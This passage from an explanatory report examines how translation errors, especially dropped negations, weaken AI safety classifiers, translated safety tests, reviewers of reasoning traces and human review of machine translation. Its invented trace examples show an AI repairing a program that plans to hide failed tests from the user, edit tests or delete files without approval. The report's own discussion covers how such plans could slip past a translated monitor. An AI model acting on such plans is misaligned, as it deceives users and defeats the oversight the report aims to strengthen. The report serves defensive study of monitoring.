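2. A neural translator, mBART-50, translates everything else into English. It originally handled about 50 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it to the others, using harmful text because they suspected that it had seen little of it before.
3. A language model with 3 billion parameters reads the English, writes a short assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe. For unsafe text, it also gives the type of harm.

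If the translator loses a negation, the third part cannot restore it. The developers added the written assessment to make the verdicts transparent, but in this case it would clearly explain the mistranslated sentence instead of the original.

They tested the system on 500 responses from an uncensored chatbot, in English and in translation.

| Result | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts labelled safe | 4% | 35% |
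| Safe texts labelled unsafe | 1% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |

Both kinds of mistake were much more common outside English, and the system labelled harmful text safe more often than it labelled harmless text unsafe. An accuracy of 70.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 55%.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures, and they list the translator as an added point of failure. Most of these failures were probably not reversals. On average, correcting the translations would have taken more than three edits for every word in the reference, which suggests that some outputs were much longer than the original. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because the texts had already been translated out of English and a mistake at that stage could count against X-Guard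 too.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tests the approach with stronger translators on toxic (abusive or hateful) text in 17 languages. The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Whether translation helped depended on the alternative. Some languages have a classifier trained on the same kind of text it is used on, such as French social media posts. Translating first did better than these classifiers in only three of seven languages. Usually no such classifier exists, and developers have to use one trained on another kind of text. Translating first did better than those in 13 of 16 languages. That count somewhat favours translation, because the researchers took the best result for each approach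 and had more combinations to choose from when they translated. When they used the same classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

The advantage grew with translation quality and with the amount of online text in the language. The researchers warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced languages and the rest.

These results are a good reason to translate when no specialised classifier exists, but they provide little evidence about reversals. Toxicity often shows in the vocabulary, and an insult keeps its insulting words even if the translator drops a "not". "The model did not delete the backups" has no such words, and its meaning depends on the negation. Rare errors also barely change AUC. If reversals made one toxic text in 1,000 look completely harmless, AUC would fall by at most 0.001.

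An LLM translator can also hide harmful text by refusing to translate it. Llama 3.1 8B did this with some of the toxic texts, so the classifier would have received a refusal instead of the abuse. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and people who checked a sample of the refused texts found that the retrained model had translated all of them. Refusals are much easier to catch than lost negations, because an overseer can treat every refusal as an alarm.

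Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, also see a benefit and a risk in translating text into English before classifying it. Translation is competitive because English classifiers are relatively mature, but a translator can introduce toxic content or obscure it, and its errors carry over into the classifier's result. They consider the risk greatest with dialects, text that mixes languages, and complex word forms.

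### Classifiers trained on translations

Some classifiers, such as PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, read text in the original language but were trained on translated examples. Of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million come from a translated English dataset, and the developers copied each safety label from the English. If the translation reversed an example's meaning, the copied label would no longer fit.

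Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *PolyGuard* that wrong or invented translations can change how toxic or risky a text is. They left out languages with few resources because no translation model handled those languages well enough. Even in the languages they included, GPT-4o rated as bad between 3% and 10% of the test translations by one of their two translators.

A human check covered 50 texts in each of 16 languages. Three people labelled both the English and the translation of each text as harmful or safe, and the majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched. Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.94 out of 1 and was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76. If about half of the texts were harmful, these scores correspond to roughly 23 changed labels among the 800 texts, six of them in Japanese. The true number could be higher, because people who label both versions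 together may be inclined to give them the same label.

A few wrong labels among more than a million training examples probably do little damage. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from the training data, one of their two larger models got worse on most tests and the other improved. A translation error that reverses the meaning of the text a classifier is checking is more serious, because the result depends on that one text.

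### Safety tests in translation

A safety test consists of prompts and a rule for marking the replies. If developers translate the prompts but keep the marking rule written for the English versions, the reply to a prompt whose meaning was reversed in translation gets the wrong mark.

For example, a test might include "Persuade my brother not to take his medicine", which a safe model should refuse. If the translation loses the "not", the model receives a harmless request, helps with it and fails the test. Another test prompt might be "Write a notice telling staff not to share passwords", which a safe model should help with. If the translation loses that "not", the model can pass the test by writing a notice that tells staff to share their passwords.

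Reversing the meaning of ten questions in 1,000 would hardly change the result of a general knowledge test. Safety tests are more vulnerable because they often measure rare failures. Suppose a model helps with two of 1,000 harmful requests, and the translator turns ten others into harmless ones. If the model helps with all ten, the test will show 12 failures, six times the true number.

The audit by Thellmann and colleagues gives some idea of how many translated test questions contain serious errors of any kind. One of the tests it covers is TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions check whether a model repeats common falsehoods. DeepL translated them into 20 European languages. Three LLMs then marked the errors, and an error type counted for a question if at least two of them marked it. They found accuracy errors in 14.6% to 30.3% of the questions, depending on the language. About three-quarters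 of these errors were major, meaning that they damaged the sense.

The audit doesn't count reversals separately. It also includes no large-scale human check of the LLMs' marks, so the real number of damaged questions could be quite different.

Some of the other faults it found were much easier to detect. In HellaSwag, 327 of 10,042 questions had at least one translation with blank answer options. A simple program can find blank options, but checking for blanks won't catch a question that has lost its "not".

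A high quality score doesn't show that a person has checked a translated test. Thellmann and colleagues compared DeepL's unedited translations of MMLU, a set of exam questions, with Google Translate versions that people had edited. The metric xCOMET, used without a reference translation, gave DeepL the higher median score in all five languages. DeepL's translations may well have been better, but someone who saw only the scores could not have told which versions people had checked.

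Human translations need checking as well. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) used a corrected edition of MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English. The corrections addressed translation errors and ambiguities, and changed 15.8% of the problems on average. The share was 20.8% in Telugu and 8.8% in English, so some problems were faulty before translation. After the corrections, average scores from COMET-QE, a program that estimates translation quality, rose by no more than 0.002 in any language.

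Native speakers checked the translated prompts in the joint test that Vij and colleagues describe. Checking prompts by hand is practical because testers can reuse them across many models. Checking replies is harder because every model writes new ones. A refusal mistranslated as "I can help with that" might look suspicious if no help followed, but reversed medical advice would not.

### Reasoning traces in other languages

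Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers can read this text, called a reasoning trace, for signs of what a model intends to do.

A model's reasoning trace is often in English even when the question isn't. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told eight open models to think in the language of each question. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, wrote 86% of its sentences in Chinese for Chinese questions, but only 10% in French for French questions and 4% in Hindi for Hindi questions. Models that ignored the instruction typically reasoned in English. The researchers could usually make a model switch by writing the opening words of its trace in the question's language, but this often made its answers worse. One model's accuracy on Bengali exam questions dropped from 56% to 34%.

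A reviewer can read an English trace without translation, but the model still has to understand the user's request. If it misreads the Hindi for "Do not delete the old files" as a request to delete them, its English trace will describe the deletion as what the user wanted. A reviewer who reads only the trace may conclude that the model followed its instructions.

Some researchers translate traces that are in other languages. Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to put traces into English, then gave them to a model in place of its own reasoning. Traces for maths problems in Swahili and Telugu usually led to more correct answers after translation than before. The translations must have preserved much of what the model needed, but in school maths that is mostly numbers and calculations, so the result is weak evidence about whether translation preserves negation.

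The same researchers tested how far a model's answer depends on its trace by changing a number in the last sentence. One 32-billion-parameter model repeated the wrong number in 12% of its answers in English, compared with 40% to 61% in the ten other languages. The end of this model's trace was therefore a better guide to its answer in those languages than in English, so mistranslating it could mislead a reviewer more. Two models from a different family mostly ignored the changed number in every language.

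Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o read traces in their original languages and label each step, for example as planning, calculation or self-checking. They found that the same behaviour could go with more correct answers in one language and fewer in another. On the corrected maths problems, more self-checking went with more correct answers in English but fewer in Swahili and Telugu. In one Swahili trace, the model kept contradicting itself and reopening questions it had already settled. If a translation of such a trace drops a negation, turning "No, that is not the right reading" into "That is the right reading", the reviewer may think the model has accepted an idea that it had just rejected.

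Traces can also reveal faults in a test. A program searched the Bengali traces for patterns and found one that GPT-4o described as discussing possible translation errors in the question. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower where this pattern occurred. A tester who sees such comments has good reason to check the question before attributing a wrong answer to the model.

### One lost "not" in a stated intention

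The maths traces contain calculations, but a reviewer of an AI system is more interested in plans. These invented examples come from a system that someone has asked to repair a program:

| Original trace | Translation without the "not" | Effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "I will not edit the tests." | "I will edit the tests." | suspects a harmless system of cheating |
| "I will not tell the user that the tests failed." | "I will tell the user that the tests failed." | misses a plan to deceive |
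| "The user has not approved the deletion. I will go ahead." | "The user has approved the deletion. I will go ahead." | misses an unauthorised action |

Plans to conceal something are often phrased as negatives, because they involve not telling someone or not recording something. A translation that drops the negation can therefore make a dishonest plan look honest.

Even so, false accusations would probably be more common than missed plans, as long as most systems behave well. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 traces contain "I will not edit the tests" and ten contain "I will not tell the user that the tests failed". If the translator loses 0.5% of negations, it produces ten false confessions of editing the tests in these 10,000 traces, but hides a plan to deceive the user only about once in every 200,000. If the system truthfully says in ten other traces that it will edit the tests, a reviewer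 who relies on the translated sentence alone will be wrong about half of the 20 apparent confessions.

Reviewers can often resolve doubts about a translated trace by checking the system's actions. If the trace describes an edit to the tests, they can look at the test files. A hidden plan is harder to catch this way, because a trace that seems honest gives reviewers no reason to look. A reviewer who routinely compares the final message to the user with the test results would still notice if the message left out a test failure, provided any translation of the message is accurate.

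### Letting a model read the original

A possible solution is to have a capable multilingual model judge the original text, so that only the human needs a translation. GPT-4o's labelling of the maths traces suggests that this can work. Ki and colleagues had native speakers check its labels for two traces each in French, Russian and Chinese, and the majority agreed with 88% to 100% of the step-type labels, depending on the language. But the check covered only six traces, all about school maths, and none of the labels recorded whether a sentence was negated.

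X-Guard's results on translated texts can be compared directly with those of Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, which judged the same texts without translating them.

| Language | X-Guard, from a translation | Llama Guard 3, from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
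| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard was more accurate in four languages and Llama Guard in three. In English, where neither used a translation, X-Guard scored 97.2% and Llama Guard 92.4%, so X-Guard had an advantage even without translation. One likely reason is that similar panels of LLMs labelled its training data and the test data. Relative to its own English score, Llama Guard lost less accuracy than X-Guard in all five European languages but more in Hindi and Thai.

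*Translate, then Detect* also found that direct reading did badly in languages with few resources. In six of seven such languages, Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity more accurately from its own English translations than from the originals. It could evidently translate the originals well enough to be useful, but it was better at judging English. PolyGuard, which reads originals and was trained in many languages, does better. On one set of safety examples, its F1 was 88% in English and 83% on versions translated into other languages.

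All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best current models probably read major languages well enough to make direct reading the better choice there, though they still need to be tested in each language. Dan and colleagues point to two weaknesses of LLM classifiers that better language skills may not fix: a classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, and its judgments of harm may not fit the local culture.

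Even if a monitor model reads the original perfectly, a person may make the final decision from a translation. Suppose the monitor correctly flags a Telugu trace because it includes a sentence meaning "I will not tell the user that the tests failed." The reviewer sees an English version without the "not", decides the monitor made a mistake and closes the case.

A written summary can also reverse the original's meaning, and it may be harder to check because it leaves out most of the text. It helps if the monitor's explanation shows whether the sentence that caused the alarm was negated, for example "The system plans *not* to tell the user", because the reviewer can then see if the translation disagrees.

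That safeguard works best if different models judge and translate the text. Suppose the monitor misreads 1% of negated sentences and the translator mistranslates 1%. If their errors are independent, both fail on one sentence in 10,000. If half of the monitor's errors are on sentences the translator also gets wrong, both fail on one in 200, 50 times as often. Using one model for both jobs makes shared errors more likely, and so may using two models from the same company. Upadhayay and Behzadan give a similar warning about their panel of LLM judges, because two of the judges came from Meta and reflected its safety standards.

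Errors can also coincide when the system under review translates its own output. For example, its Telugu reply might leave out the negation in a warning not to take two medicines together. Asked to translate that reply into English, the same model could write the usual warning, "Do not take these medicines together." The overseer would read good advice, although the user had received the opposite. This is a conjecture, but Oksanen found that back-translation repaired planted errors in much the same way.

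### What a direct measurement would need

None of these studies reports how many oversight verdicts were wrong because a translation reversed the meaning. Upadhayay and Behzadan come closest. They traced wrong verdicts to bad translations but didn't separate lost negations from garbled text.

A direct study could use real AI outputs in several languages. Bilingual reviewers would judge the originals, other reviewers would judge machine translations, and someone who reads both languages would look for the cause of each difference. The second group would also need to judge some texts twice, because reviewers sometimes change their minds even when the translation has no errors.

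The study would have to be large. If translators lose 1% of negations, the researchers would need about 3,000 negated sentences to collect 30 reversals. At a rate of 0.1%, they would need 30,000. Planting reversals would take much less work and would show what reviewers do when they encounter a reversal, but not how often they encounter one.

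## Rules and sampling for human review of translations

The surest way to catch a translation that reverses the meaning of a sentence is to have someone who reads both languages check it. US health-care rules and Canadian government policy require such a reviewer for some machine translations, mainly those that reach patients or the public. People overseeing AI through translated outputs have far more text to check, so they must choose which sentences a bilingual reviewer will read.

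### What the law requires

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including discrimination against people with limited English. Its regulations, as they stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, deal with machine translation directly. A qualified human translator must review the output if any of these is true:

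- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* explains why the health department proposed requiring post-editing. The department accepted that machine translation had become more accurate, but its review of the literature found error rates too high for actual use. Those studies predate LLM translators. The proposed requirement still covers LLMs, because the department defined machine translation as any instant, automated translation of text without a qualified human translator.

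The department later sent health providers a letter about these duties. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the department asked for the review "as soon as practicable", which seems to let patients receive translations before anyone has checked them. The department also warned that employees who merely describe themselves as proficient in a language don't meet the translation requirements.

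The rule's wording is broad enough to help a hospital overseer who reads only a translation, though the rule isn't about such overseers. If staff machine-translate a patient's Telugu message into English and accuracy is essential, the rule appears to require a review of the English too. It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot that writes its own replies in Telugu, because there is no original text to translate. The rule doesn't apply to an AI company that reads translated reasoning traces, unless the company runs a health program with federal money.

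Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. "Interpret" here means understanding what an output signifies, such as what a risk score of 0.8 implies. The article isn't about translation and doesn't mention overseers who can't read the output's language. One could argue that nobody can correctly interpret a refusal whose "not" has disappeared in translation, and that trusting a fluent translation is itself a form of automation bias. Both arguments seem sound, but they rest on general wording and don't establish how many translations a company should check.

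Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, so whether the article already applies to a particular system depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Canada's GCtranslate

GCtranslate is the Canadian government's tool for translating between English and French. The Translation Bureau, which employs the government's professional translators, developed it and trained it on their past work. It started in one department in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) describes a gradual extension to the whole public service between April 2026 and March 2027.

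Canada's review requirement depends on the purpose of the translation. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, a professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For other translations, the notice strongly recommends a review but does not specify who should do it. The government will reassess this policy within two years.

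Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a presentation for users, tells them to review every output carefully and consider whether an error could endanger health or safety, lead to legal proceedings, embarrass the government or violate the Official Languages Act. Its list of documents where errors could be serious includes laws, Cabinet papers, contracts and health advisories. Its list of suitable documents includes informal emails, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings.

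Sorting by type of document is easy to follow, but it can't protect every important sentence. Minutes are often the only record of a decision. If "The committee did not approve the release" loses its "not", the translated minutes record an approval that the committee refused to give. Even a careful reviewer can't find this error if they read only English, and about 30% of GCtranslate's translations go from French to English. The presentation also reports user satisfaction above 90%, which is weak evidence about reversals because users who can't read the original rarely find out about them.

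MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. It is unclear whether any of them reversed a meaning. The best-known bad translation in this debate is older than the tool. In *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) describe a Translation Bureau slide deck from December 2024 with a picture of a sign, apparently at a security checkpoint. The English tells people to put their keys, coins and phones "in a bin", and the French tells them to put these things in the garbage. In another example, a road sign telling cyclists to ride in "single file" uses the French word for a computer file or folder of documents. The first mistake could lead someone to throw away a phone, but neither strictly reverses the meaning.

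The supply of reviewers is shrinking as the amount of machine translation grows. The Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The plan cites falling demand for traditional translation, as departments turn to free online services or build their own AI tools. A government spokesperson said the final number could vary and would include managers and administrative staff. The employees' union, whose members have jobs at stake, objects that French speakers will suffer most, since more than 90% of the government's translations are from English into French. One of its officials also told Reevely and Hemmadi that public servants who use AI can still ask for a human review, which adds to the translators' work.

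The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* reports that professionals translated about 253 million words in that fiscal year, while GCtranslate translated about 380 million between its launch and the end of June 2026, a little over a year. Most of the public service did not yet have the tool during that period. If we assume that checking a translation takes half as long as writing one, checking all of GCtranslate's output would have taken about three-quarters as much work as the professionals' translations for the fiscal year.

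### Three ways to spend a reviewer's time

An AI company with millions of chatbot replies has the same problem on a larger scale. Its bilingual reviewers could read everything, read only the sentences that an automatic detector flags, or read the flagged sentences plus a random sample of the others.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 translated sentences are reversed. The detector finds 90 of these and also flags 4,995 good translations. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every reversal they read and check 100 sentences an hour, an invented speed.

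| What reviewers read | Sentences | Hours | Reversals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flagged sentences | 5,085 | 51 | 90 |
| Flagged sentences and 3,000 random others | 8,085 | 81 | 90, occasionally 91 |

The random sample is meant to measure what the detector misses. It takes 30 hours to review and is unlikely to catch a reversed sentence, since only ten of the 94,915 unflagged sentences are reversed and a sample of 3,000 has a 27% chance of containing any of them.

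Reviewers who read only flagged sentences learn how many of the alarms are real, but not how many reversals the detector missed, because those are among the unflagged sentences. If they find 45 reversals, the detector could have caught 45 out of 50, which is very good, or 45 out of 100, which is poor. When a detector starts missing more reversals, the number of confirmed reversals falls, which may look like an improvement.

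Reading everything would answer the question but cost twelve times as much as the third option. Planting reversals and counting how many the detector catches is cheaper, but planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably make the detector look better than it is.

A full review still makes sense for short texts that many people or systems rely on, such as safety policies and the prompts in a safety test. A 300-sentence policy would take three hours to review at this speed, and one reversed rule could affect every decision based on it. Outputs and reasoning traces are too numerous to read in full, so sampling is more useful for them.

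### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check n randomly chosen sentences and find no reversals, the true reversal rate is probably low but may not be zero. If that rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that the sample contains no reversals is (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier calculation for whole documents.

The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

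n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is often called the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 sentences shows that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean sentences, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. The limits given earlier for small test sets follow from the same rule.

In the example, if reviewers found no reversals in a sample of 3,000 unflagged sentences, they could conclude that fewer than about 95 of all the unflagged sentences are reversed. The detector found 90 reversals, so if it missed 95, it caught only 49% of the total. To show that it catches at least 80%, the reviewers would need to check about 12,700 unflagged sentences and find no reversals. Even if only ten unflagged sentences were reversed, a sample of that size would probably contain at least one of them.

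Finding a reversal doesn't make the sample useless, but it raises the limit.

| Reversals found | Highest plausible rate, if n = 3,000 | Sample needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 7,750 |

The reviewers have to choose the sample size in advance. If they find one reversal in 3,000 sentences and then keep adding sentences until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. An overseer who expects a few reversals should plan for a larger sample, because even a translator that reverses one sentence in 2,000 has a 22% chance of producing a sample of 3,000 with no reversals.

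Reviewers also miss some reversals. If they notice only 80% of them, checking 3,000 sentences is equivalent to checking about 2,400 perfectly, and finding none shows a rate below 1 in 800. A manager could estimate this percentage by adding a few known reversals to the reviewers' work, though natural reversals may again be harder to spot than planted ones.

The sentences have to come from many documents. Errors tend to cluster, so 3,000 sentences from ten long policies give a less reliable result than 3,000 from a thousand reports. The result applies only to the language pair, the kind of text and the version of the translator that the reviewers sampled. An overseer could review 250 sentences a month for a year, but would have to start again if the provider replaced the translator partway through.

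### Sending every "not" and "must" to a reviewer

Bilingual reviewers can also check every sentence that contains a negation or a modal verb. A program can pick out these sentences without an error detector. It has to search the original, because a translation that has lost its "not" no longer contains the word the program is looking for. Searching the translation as well would catch negations that the translator added.

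The amount of work depends on the text. The shares of negated sentences that Hossain and colleagues measured, from about 10% in some news to 30% in conversation, would mean 10,000 to 30,000 sentences out of 100,000. Modal verbs add to this, but some sentences contain both, so the total is

share to review = share negated + share with a modal − share with both

If 20% of sentences are negated, 15% have a modal verb and 5% have both, reviewers would have to read 30% of them. These three figures are illustrative, since no one seems to have measured them for AI outputs. At 100 sentences an hour, the 30,000 sentences would take 300 hours, about six times as long as reviewing the detector's alarms. In a safety policy, where most sentences state a duty or a ban, the program would select nearly everything and save little time.

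The extra work means the overseer doesn't have to rely on a detector that may fail on the same sentences as the translator. The program only has to identify sentences that contain a negation. The program would still miss reversals without an obvious cue, such as the Lithuanian adjective for "acquitting", a sarcastic "Yeah, right" or a contronym like "sanctioned".

An overseer who doesn't have 300 hours could instead use the program to improve the random sample. If 10% of sentences are negated, a sample of 3,000 contains only about 300 negated ones. Even if all 300 are translated correctly, the translator could still be losing one negation in 100. Reviewing a random 1,500 sentences with a negation and a random 1,500 without takes the same 30 hours. If reviewers find no errors, the error rate in each group is unlikely to be above 1 in 500.
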